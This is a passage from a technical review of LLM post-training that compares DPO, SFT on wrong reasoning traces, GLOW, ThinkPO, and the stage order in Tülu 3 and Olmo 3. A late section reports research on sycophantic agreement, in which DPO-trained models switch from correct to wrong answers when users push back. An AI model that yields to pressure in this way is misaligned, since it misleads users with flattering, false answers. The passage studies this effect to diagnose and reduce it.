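$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

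Here $A(x,y)$ is the reward of response $y$ minus the average reward for the problem. The expectation is over the current model's responses, so each response affects the update in proportion to its current probability. A wrong response with a probability of 20% is pushed down strongly. Once its probability has fallen to 0.1%, it appears in one sample in a thousand and the push almost stops. DPO trains on the same rejected trace in every epoch, however improbable it has become, and only the shrinking weight on the pair limits the push.

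Online sampling also reveals new mistakes. In the earlier example, a model trained with DPO to prefer "No" over "Never" became much more likely to answer "Yes". A reinforcement learning run would soon have sampled "Yes" and penalised it, whereas the DPO pair contained only "No" and "Never".

Reinforcement learning may also preserve a model's other abilities better than SFT does, because it changes the model less. Lin and colleagues review two studies in which reinforcement learning changed the model's behaviour less than SFT did. One of the studies attributes this to training on the model's own samples, which preference pairs written by other models do not provide. Sampling new pairs from the model in each round, as Pang and colleagues do, is closer to online training, but the pairs still stay fixed within a round.

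### Imitating wrong traces

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning from Mistakes* that SFT on incorrect traces transferred to other subjects better than SFT on correct ones, which seems to conflict with contrastive training.

Qwen3-8B generated the traces for mathematics problems from OpenMathReasoning and for questions from MMLU. The researchers labelled a trace positive if its answer matched the reference and negative otherwise. They dropped traces longer than 8,192 tokens, then sampled equal numbers of positive and negative traces, about 3,600 of each for mathematics and 8,700 of each for MMLU. They ran SFT for 20 epochs on four Qwen2.5 models and one Llama model.

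The next table gives average accuracy, in per cent, after training on mathematics. "General" covers MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks. "Other" covers a planning benchmark and a medical one.

| Model | Mathematics: right traces | Mathematics: wrong traces | General: right traces | General: wrong traces | Other: right traces | Other: wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
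| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.60 | 37.20 | 41.50 | 52.39 | 45.01 | 48.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.51 | 53.48 | 51.44 | 66.19 | 50.99 | 55.40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.24 | 63.75 | 65.85 | 75.81 | 63.89 | 65.25 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.01 | 74.08 | 71.31 | 81.17 | 66.56 | 68.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.67 | 20.49 | 36.72 | 51.07 | 39.50 | 49.24 |

Wrong traces led by about 12 points on general reasoning and 4 points on the other benchmarks, averaged over the five models. The lead on general reasoning is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

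Training on MMLU gave weaker evidence. Mathematics was now the unfamiliar subject, and models trained on wrong traces scored an average of 2.0 points higher on it, though the two largest models did slightly better with right traces. The mathematics average also includes a competition test with only 40 problems, four of which account for 2.5 of the 3.6 points by which wrong traces led for Qwen2.5-7B.

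### The explanation from diversity

Tian and colleagues explain the result by arguing that wrong solutions fail in many different ways, while correct ones resemble one another. They sorted the wrong traces into 9 main types, using categories based on *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), which classified errors from human annotations. They compare these types to the "environments" in invariant risk minimisation, a method for finding features that are useful in every environment. But ordinary SFT pools all the traces, without the constraint across environments that this method imposes.

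The researchers also take the slower fall in loss on wrong traces as a sign of less overfitting, but their checkpoints give this little support. If right traces caused overfitting, scores in other subjects should fall as training continues. Instead, Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU-Pro score after training on right traces rose slightly, from 30.3% at epoch 5 to 32.7% at epoch 20. With wrong traces, it was already 44.0% at epoch 5 and reached 53.7%. The loss may also have fallen more slowly because the wrong traces came from harder problems.

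The last part is exploration. The researchers measured the model's uncertainty about each next token by its entropy:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v) \log p_t(v)$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Entropy during reasoning on unfamiliar subjects averaged 0.917 after training on wrong traces and 0.669 after training on right ones. The models trained on wrong traces wrote "wait" and "maybe" more often, and were more likely to solve an unfamiliar problem at least once in 4 to 32 attempts. Higher entropy may have helped them explore, or it may result from training on more varied text.

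### GLOW

The researchers then developed a way to train on right and wrong traces together, called gain-based loss weighting (GLOW). It gives more weight to traces on which the model is making little progress. For trace $i$ in epoch $t$, the progress is the fall in its loss since the previous epoch, and the weight depends on that fall:

$$\Delta_i^{(t)} = \ell_i^{(t-1)} - \ell_i^{(t)}, \qquad w_i^{(t)} = \alpha\big(1 - \sigma(\beta \Delta_i^{(t)})\big)$$

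Here $\ell_i$ is the SFT loss on the trace, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants unrelated to those in earlier formulas. All weights are 1 in the first epoch. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 12$, a trace whose loss did not change gets a weight of 0.50, and one whose loss fell by 0.1 gets 0.23. GLOW does not use the correctness labels.

After training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.44% on general reasoning with SFT on correct traces alone, 65.60% with plain SFT on a mixture of correct and incorrect traces, and 67.25% with GLOW. Most of the improvement therefore came from including the incorrect traces. GLOW also prepared the model better for reinforcement learning. After the same GRPO training, the model that began with GLOW scored 76.47% on MMLU, compared with 72.82% for the one that began with plain SFT.

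It is less clear that GLOW works by favouring wrong traces. On MMLU data, the average fall in loss per epoch differed by at most 0.023 between right and wrong traces. With $\beta = 12$, a difference of that size changes the weight by no more than 0.07$\alpha$. GLOW may mainly be separating easy traces from hard ones, regardless of whether their answers are right.

### Were the wrong traces wrong?

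In one example, a graph shows the distance Sam has driven, with 40 miles marked at every second grid line. The trace counts 40 miles for every line, so it doubles the distance to 320 miles and gives an average speed of 64 miles per hour instead of 32. Every step after the misreading is valid.

But most of the mathematics traces marked wrong may have been sound. Tian and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro each problem, its reference answer and the trace, and had it choose one error category. It put 2,599 of the 3,660 traces, or 71%, under "evaluation system errors". Their prompt limits this category to two faults in the answer check, an incorrect reference answer and a failure to parse a correct answer.

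A single model assigned the labels, with no reported human check, so the true share could be quite different. Even so, the labels undermine the argument from diversity. If they are right, only 1,061 of the mathematics traces contained an error the model itself made, and the largest category does not describe a kind of reasoning. The set labelled "right" may also contain faulty steps.

In the MMLU data, the same category covered only 23% of the wrong traces. MMLU therefore had the larger share of real errors but gave smaller transfer gains. One would expect the opposite if the errors were what helped, although the two experiments also tested transfer to different subjects.

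The researchers do not report matching the right and wrong traces by problem, so the two sets may also have come from different problems. Problems whose answers are hard to parse probably have unusual answer forms, such as several values or a letter. Training on them could teach a model to answer in more formats, which would help on multiple-choice tests. Llama-3.1-8B shows how much format matters in these scores. Before training, it scored 66.5% on MMLU but 0.5% on MMLU-Pro, far below chance. Training on right traces lowered its MMLU score to 42.0%, more likely because it learned the wrong answer format than because it forgot that much.

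The traces in the matched-budget experiment had similar properties. Hou and colleagues had two language models grade 10,000 wrong traces from each source, and the models judged the intermediate steps correct or mostly correct in 91% and 82% of cases. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong traces, or about a tenth, with new correct ones changed the general reasoning score only from 43.7 to 43.4. That is too few replacements to show that correctness is irrelevant.

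### How imitation and contrast could both help

Researchers report better transfer both from imitating wrong traces, which makes them more likely, and from contrastive training, which makes them less likely. The same conflict appears in the matched-budget study. GRPO made wrong attempts less likely and produced a model that scored 43.8, while SFT made them more likely and produced one that scored 43.7.

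If most of the imitated traces were sound, SFT on them is close to ordinary SFT on good traces, and much of the conflict disappears. The rejected traces in the multi-table study, by contrast, came from a model instructed to corrupt a correct solution.

Even a trace with a real mistake can be useful for both SFT and DPO, because the two losses act mainly on different tokens. Suppose a trace of 300 tokens has a mistake in 20 of them. SFT trains on all 300, including the 280 that are valid reasoning. If the trace is paired with a correct one that shares most of its steps, DPO's loss acts mostly on the mistake. The large share of valid tokens could explain why wrong traces do little harm in SFT, but not why they would work better than correct ones.

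The starting models also differed. Tian and colleagues began with pretrained models, which may benefit from almost any example of long reasoning. Contrastive training usually begins after SFT, when a model can already reason at length and has more to gain from avoiding mistakes.

The diversity account could still be correct, but contrastive training would need a different explanation, because lowering the probability of rejected responses has a squeezing effect that would reduce exploration.

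An experiment could separate these explanations in five steps.

1. Sample many traces per problem from one model and keep the problems with both right and wrong answers.
2. Regrade the wrong traces by hand or with a reliable checker, and divide them into sound traces that the original check rejected and traces with real errors.
3. Match the right, sound-but-rejected and faulty sets for problem difficulty, length and answer form. Run SFT on each set from the same pretrained model.
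4. Starting from the model trained on right traces, continue SFT in one run and add a contrastive term in two others, one with the sound traces as rejected responses and one with the faulty traces.
5. Test each model on all four kinds of shift, and count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.

Repeating the SFT runs from an instruction-tuned model would test the effect of the starting point. Each explanation predicts a different pattern.

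| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Most of the "wrong" traces were sound | SFT transfers well from the sound-but-rejected traces and worse from the faulty ones; contrast helps only when the rejected traces are faulty |
| Errors add useful variety | SFT on the faulty traces transfers best, even with matched problems |
| The two sets covered different problems or answer forms | The advantage of wrong traces disappears once the sets match |
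| Pretrained models benefit from any long reasoning | SFT on faulty traces helps the pretrained model but not the instruction-tuned one |

Two of the checks require no new training. Researchers could regrade the 3,660 mathematics traces and count how many of the existing models' errors on MMLU-Pro were answers the grader failed to parse.

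## Preference tuning after instruction tuning

Most of the contrastive runs described so far started from a model already trained with SFT. Two properties of the DPO loss explain this order.

DPO only reweights the reference model's responses, by the factor $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is a response's reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000. If the reference model gives sound worked solutions a combined probability of 1%, DPO raises it to 99.6%. If their combined probability is one in a million, DPO raises it to only about 2%. A pretrained model may well continue a mathematics problem with another problem, so SFT first makes a worked solution the likely continuation.

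Second, the terms for whatever both traces share largely cancel. If both traces contain step-by-step reasoning and end with an answer in the expected format, DPO barely teaches the model to do either, whereas SFT teaches both.

The pairs should also be close to what the model would write, to limit the squeezing effect. The simplest way is to sample them from the SFT model. *Learning When to Reason for Text-to-SQL via SFT and DPO* (2026) describes a model that learns to decide whether a database question needs written reasoning. For each question, the researchers sampled 16 responses with reasoning and 16 without from the SFT model, and used a frozen copy of that model as the reference. When all 16 responses without reasoning were correct, they used one of them as the chosen response.

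### How much SFT, and at what learning rate

Wang and colleagues saved checkpoints from early in an SFT run and trained each with DPO. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose quickly with the length of the SFT stage, and most of the gain came within about 150 updates, or some 19,000 examples, a tenth of the dataset. But SFT can last too long. In the star-graph task, an over-trained model made so few mistakes on its training problems that per-step DPO had too little to correct.

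The SFT learning rate also matters. Wang and colleagues lowered it from the 2 × 10⁻⁵ usual in this line of work and left the DPO settings unchanged. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates in per cent, adjusted for response length.

| Model | SFT learning rate | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.8 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.3 | 19.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.7 | 15.6 |
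| Mistral-7B | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.7 | 21.5 |

The lower rate added at most 1 point after SFT but 2 to 6 points after DPO. With SimPO as the second stage, Llama gained 5 points, but Mistral's score on Arena-Hard, which also uses a language model as judge, fell from 22.6% to 14.9%. Differences in software could explain part of the gap between the two rates, because Wang and colleagues trained the lower-rate models themselves but used checkpoints released by Meng and colleagues for the usual rate.

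A model that scores lower after SFT can score higher after DPO. When Wang and colleagues replaced the SFT loss with the version derived from Pearson's χ² divergence, Llama scored lower after SFT (5.1% against 6.3%) and slightly higher after DPO (20.1% against 19.4%). The same happened with Mistral. Developers who choose an SFT checkpoint by its own benchmark scores may therefore miss the best starting point for DPO. These tests all measured instruction following, and the effect on reasoning could be different.

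### The order of stages in Tülu 3

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) applied SFT, then DPO, then RLVR to Llama 3.1 models of three sizes. SFT used about 940,000 prompts, and DPO used several hundred thousand preference pairs. Some pairs included responses from the SFT model, and others came entirely from other models. RLVR used about 30,000 prompts in mathematics and instruction following whose answers a program could check.

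| Model size | Test | SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Average | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| 8 billion | GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| 8 billion | MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| 70 billion | Average | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| 70 billion | MATH | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| 405 billion | Average | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |
| 405 billion | MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |

DPO provided most of the improvement in the two smaller models. In the smallest, however, AlpacaEval 2 accounts for 43% of the rise in the average score, which suggests that much of the rise reflects chat responses that were better liked. In the largest model, DPO lowered the MATH score by 3.5 points, and RLVR then raised it by more than that.

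DPO needed careful tuning. In trials on an early SFT checkpoint that averaged 55.7, ordinary DPO scored 55.2 and two SimPO runs scored 51.8 and 52.9. Only a length-normalised version of DPO beat the checkpoint:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\frac{h_w}{|y_w|} - \beta\,\frac{h_l}{|y_l|}\right)$$

This loss divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the trace, to reduce the sensitivity to length that *SteadyThought* (2026) also notes. It did not guarantee an improvement either. With the same learning rate and $\beta = 5$, one epoch gave an average of 57.3 and three epochs gave 53.4, which is worse than no preference training.

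Lambert and colleagues also compared DPO with PPO, which used a reward model trained on the same preferences. PPO scored slightly lower and took 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one. They had not tuned the reward model, so PPO's lower score does not show that DPO is the better algorithm.

### Olmo 3: DPO where more SFT does harm

The Allen Institute for AI developed both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. The Olmo 3 models have 7 and 32 billion parameters. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) kept the order of stages but changed the preference data for the reasoning branch, Olmo 3 Think. Following the quality-gap recipe, they took every chosen trace from Qwen3-32B and every rejected trace from Qwen3-0.6B.

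They tested this data on a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model that had already undergone SFT on long reasoning traces. One run continued SFT on the chosen traces, and another used DPO on the pairs. The table gives scores in per cent. ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles, AGIEval contains exam questions and HumanEval tests Python programming.

| Test | SFT | More SFT on chosen traces | DPO |
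|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 71.0 | 61.0 | 75.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| HumanEval | 88.1 | 83.4 | 91.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 56.5 | 49.8 | 60.9 |
| AGIEval | 76.4 | 73.9 | 79.7 |
| GPQA | 45.1 | 40.2 | 48.4 |
| BBH | 83.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 |
| MMLU | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| IFEval | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| Average | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

Further SFT lowered all ten scores. DPO raised seven, including all four in mathematics and programming, and lowered the other three. Extra exposure to the chosen traces is therefore unlikely to explain the DPO gain.

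Why SFT did harm is less clear. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that the chosen traces were weaker than those the model had already imitated. But Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen traces, outscored the SFT model on all ten tests, so the student was learning from responses better than its own. The harm may instead come from switching to a different model's style late in training, or from a temporary drop like the one Ren, Wang and colleagues found.

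The next experiment tested whether DPO is still useful when RLVR follows. The researchers ran 1,000 steps of RLVR on a 7-billion-parameter SFT model, with and without a DPO stage first.

| Test | SFT | SFT, DPO | SFT, RLVR | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 70.0 | 73.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| HumanEval | 88.2 | 91.4 | 87.9 | 89.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 |
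| ZebraLogic | 57.9 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 62.9 |
| AGIEval | 77.2 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 80.1 |
| GPQA | 45.8 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 50.2 |
| BBH | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 86.8 |
| MMLU | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.4 | 77.9 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| Average | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 |

Combining SFT, DPO and RLVR gave the best average, 2.2 points above SFT and RLVR without DPO. A third of that lead comes from GPQA alone, and each score is from a single run. RLVR after DPO slightly lowered the scores on AIME 2024, HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. Its largest gain was on IFEval, where it more than reversed the drop from DPO.

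The advantage of starting from DPO depended on the test. On Omega, a mathematics benchmark that RLVR targeted directly, both starting points led to similar results. On AlpacaEval 2, which RLVR did not improve, the DPO model kept its lead. Lambert and colleagues had reported similar findings on GSM8K in Tülu 3. RLVR reached the same reward on the training problems from either starting point, but the SFT model had to change more to get there, and the stronger starting model usually scored better on the test.

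The experiment fixed the number of RLVR steps, so the three-stage model had more training in total, and a longer RLVR run from the SFT model might narrow the difference. But DPO takes little compute compared with RLVR on long traces. The DPO stage for the smallest Tülu 3 model took 10 hours on eight GPUs, whereas the RLVR run for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 15 days on a larger cluster, or 6 days with faster software.

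### Pipelines without DPO

In the smallest Tülu 3 model, DPO raised the MATH score by 10.5 points and RLVR raised it by 1.7. RLVR contributed more than DPO in the later Instruct branch of Olmo 3, which answers without a long reasoning trace. Its 32-billion-parameter version scored 12.7% on AIME 2024 after SFT, 35.2% after DPO and 67.8% after RLVR.

Some pipelines omit preference training. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 RL-Zero by running RLVR directly on the pretrained model, as DeepSeek had done with R1-Zero. Accuracy on AIME rose sharply within a few hundred steps and then more slowly. The team built RL-Zero mainly for research on reinforcement learning and kept SFT and DPO in its flagship models.

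RL-Zero starts from a model that has already had some training similar to SFT, because the last part of Olmo 3's pretraining included instructions and reasoning traces. An early version with too little reasoning data in that part did not produce longer responses as RLVR went on, and did not learn to backtrack or check its answers.

Other pipelines stop after DPO, including the text-to-SQL model above and the formal-reasoning models of Ganguly and colleagues. So recent open recipes have at least three forms:

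| Stages | Examples |
|---|---|
| SFT, DPO, RLVR | Tülu 3, Olmo 3 Think, Olmo 3 Instruct |
| SFT, DPO | Text-to-SQL model, formal-reasoning models |
| RLVR alone | Olmo 3 RL-Zero, DeepSeek-R1-Zero |

### Preferring long traces over short ones

*Thinking Preference Optimization* (ThinkPO) applies DPO once SFT on long reasoning traces stops helping. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, and accuracy on MATH-500 levelled off after roughly 1,200 updates. They then reused the long traces as chosen responses and took short ones from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as rejected responses. Both responses gave the same answer in 8,080 of the 10,080 pairs, so DPO mostly trained the model to prefer the length and style of the long traces.

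| Test | SFT | SFT, then ThinkPO |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 82.8 | 83.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| GPQA | 35.4 | 36.9 |
| GSM8K | 93.9 | 93.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.5 | 46.9 |
| Average | 55.3 | 57.4 |

The 8.6% accuracy increase reported in the abstract is the mean of the relative changes on five tests, and most of it comes from AIME. AIME has 30 problems, so its 33.5% increase amounts to two more correct answers. Without AIME, the average score rises by 0.9 points. On DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, ThinkPO raised the MATH-500 score from 87.4% to 91.2% but lowered AIME from 56.7% to 43.3%, and the average over the five tests fell by 1.3 points. Responses became longer on every test for both models.

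ThinkPO could not replace SFT on long traces. When the researchers ran SFT on short solutions instead, ThinkPO raised the MATH-500 score only from 57.8% to 59.0%. That run started from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, so the gap to 82.8% is not due to the traces alone.

An earlier version of the experiment gives limited support. In *[Research Preview] Thinking Preference Optimization*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used 5,000 preference pairs in which both answers were correct. Training on these pairs raised Llama-3.1-8B's MATH-500 score from 23.0% to 28.4% when the model had first been through SFT on one set of long traces, but by only 1.6 points when it had been through SFT on another.

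*Marco-o1 v2* (2025) recommends the opposite preference, proposing the longest traces for SFT and the shortest for DPO. It reports that DPO on long traces tends to teach small distilled models to imitate long thinking superficially. Its pairs set a correct chosen trace against a wrong rejected one, so they favour correct answers as well as short traces. Most ThinkPO pairs do not favour correct answers in this way. The added preference for correct answers may be why the advice in *Marco-o1 v2* differs from the finding in *ChainPrune* that preferring short traces harms reasoning.

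The size of the length difference may matter as well as its direction. ThinkPO compared three sets of 1,000 pairs with average differences of 621, 1,525 and 4,758 tokens. The set with the smallest difference gave the best average score, but nearly all of its lead came from AIME. Olmo 3 provides better evidence for keeping the difference small. Ettinger and colleagues limited it to 100 tokens in conversational pairs for the Instruct branch. This lowered mathematics scores after DPO but led to a better model after RLVR, perhaps because shorter responses made better use of RLVR's length limit.

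### Sycophantic agreement

The Instruct branch also shows that preference pairs can pass on an unwanted trait. Its DPO data contains about 125,000 pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from the responses of 23 models, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that training on this data made the model much more likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure.

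The test used 1,000 MMLU questions that every model in the study answered correctly. After each answer, the user objected with one of 11 messages, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of conversations in which the model then switched to a wrong answer. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, the rate was 12.5% after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after RLVR.

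To find the cause, Blank and colleagues retrained the SFT model on different parts of the data.

| Training after the first SFT stage | Sycophantic agreement rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| DPO on all the preference data | 31.6% |
| DPO on the Qwen pairs only | 38.1% |
| DPO on the Qwen pairs with labels reversed | 0.6% |
| DPO on the GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| SFT on the chosen responses from all the data | 21.3% |

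The rise from SFT on the chosen responses was 46% as large as the rise from DPO. Six other contrastive losses, including KTO, SimPO and ORPO, gave rates between 32% and 45%, so the effect is not specific to DPO.

Almost nothing in the data looks sycophantic. Only 11 examples involve a user correcting a fact, and in those both the chosen and rejected responses comply. A language model labelled 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user's stated view. When exactly one response endorsed a false claim, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. At face value, training on these pairs should discourage the model from endorsing false claims.

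### The log-ratio account

Blank and colleagues trace the effect to the two models that wrote the responses. Suppose model $C$ writes every chosen response and model $R$ every rejected one. For two unlabelled responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, Bayes' rule gives the probability that $y_1$ is the chosen one:

$$\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \log\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $\log(p_C/p_R)$ as the reward. With ordinary DPO, unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training would therefore lead to

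$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Anything that $C$ does more often than $R$ becomes more common in the student, even if it is unrelated to quality. The student can also end up doing it more often than either teacher. Qwen3-32B gave in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6% of the time, yet the student trained on their pairs gave in 38.1% of the time.

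To test the account, Blank and colleagues trained 15 more models on pairs from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families. They used $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the teachers' sycophantic agreement rates, to predict the student's rate. The log-ratio accounted for about three quarters of the variation between students ($R^2 = 0.76$). The table shows two informative pairs of teachers, each in both directions. Rates are in per cent, and the student started at 12.5%.

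| Chosen model | Rejected model | Chosen model's rate | Rejected model's rate | Student's rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-32B | 46.4 | 27.1 | 17.9 |
| OLMo-2-32B | OLMo-2-7B | 27.1 | 46.4 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | 5.3 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 6.6 |

The OLMo rows support the account. The smaller OLMo model is the more sycophantic of the two, and choosing its responses raised the student's sycophancy rate, so the effect is not simply that students copy larger models. The Qwen rows contradict the account, because choosing responses from the slightly less sycophantic 14B model nearly doubled the student's rate, while choosing those from the 4B model halved it.

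The teachers' rates come from conversations with pushback, which the training data hardly contains, so the account holds only if a model's tendency to give in leaves faint traces in its ordinary writing. Other differences between the teachers, such as a general readiness to follow instructions, could have the same effect on the student without showing up in $s_C$ and $s_R$.

### Filtering and its limits

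If the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset, removing the worst examples should not help much. Blank and colleagues scored each pair by how closely the difference between its two responses matched the change DPO made inside the model. Removing the 60,000 highest-scoring pairs did not reduce sycophancy. In earlier work on a different fault, removing 30,000 pairs chosen by this method reduced the behaviour by 63%.

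The amount of data mattered more. Training on 10,000 random Qwen pairs gave a sycophancy rate of 14.3%, 50,000 gave 27.3% and 100,000 gave 33.0%. Stopping early could therefore limit sycophancy, but at the expense of lower benchmark scores. Ettinger and colleagues found that AlpacaEval 2 and ZebraLogic scores peaked at about 75,000 to 100,000 such pairs, by which point most of the rise in sycophancy had already happened.

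Changing the teachers is more promising. In Tülu 3, where GPT-4o chose the pairs from many models' responses, DPO lowered the sycophancy rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues regenerated the responses with the two Qwen models and repeated the DPO stage, the rate rose to 27.0%. They recommend either a varied pool of models with a judge or teachers with similar sycophancy rates. In Olmo 3's development runs, the Qwen pairs and the GPT-judged pairs gave similar benchmark averages (57.6 and 57.4), and combining them gave 60.4.

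Reversing the labels is not a remedy, despite the rate of 0.6%, because the resulting model scored 39.3% on MMLU, down from 56.3% after SFT, partly because it often failed to state an answer within the length limit. The 12.5% rate after SFT also makes the starting model look better than it was. When the user named a specific wrong option, it already gave in 97.5% of the time. DPO barely changed that figure, but it made the model yield to vaguer objections as well. The tests required an answer without reasoning, so they do not show whether Olmo 3 Think has the same problem.

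### Other side effects

The scores at each stage show some smaller drops. The safety score averages a set of tests, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. IFBench is similar to IFEval but harder.

| Measure | Model | SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Tülu 3, 8 billion | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Safety | Tülu 3, 70 billion | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Safety | Olmo 3 Instruct, 7 billion | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
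| Safety | Olmo 3.1 Instruct, 32 billion | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| IFEval | Olmo 3 Think, 7 billion | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| IFBench | Olmo 3 Think, 32 billion | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 |
| HumanEval | Tülu 3, 8 billion | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 |

Safety scores fell after DPO in three of the four models, and RLVR reversed little or none of the drop. Instruction following fell slightly in Olmo 3 Think, but RLVR trains it directly and raised it well above its earlier level. Without a continued-SFT run for each measure, it is hard to say how much of a drop comes from the contrastive loss and how much from the choice of prompts.

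Results on diversity depend on how researchers measure it. Ettinger and colleagues found that the DPO version of Olmo 3 Think had lower entropy than the SFT version, meaning its next-token choices were less varied. But it could solve a larger set of problems, as it was more likely to solve an AIME problem at least once, even with 32 attempts.

Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, has received less attention. The main Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 evaluations measure accuracy, win rates and safety, so a model could become overconfident without its scores changing. This is plausible because DPO pushes the model to keep widening the margin between two responses when one is always preferred. Testing it would require comparing confidence with accuracy on the same questions before and after DPO.
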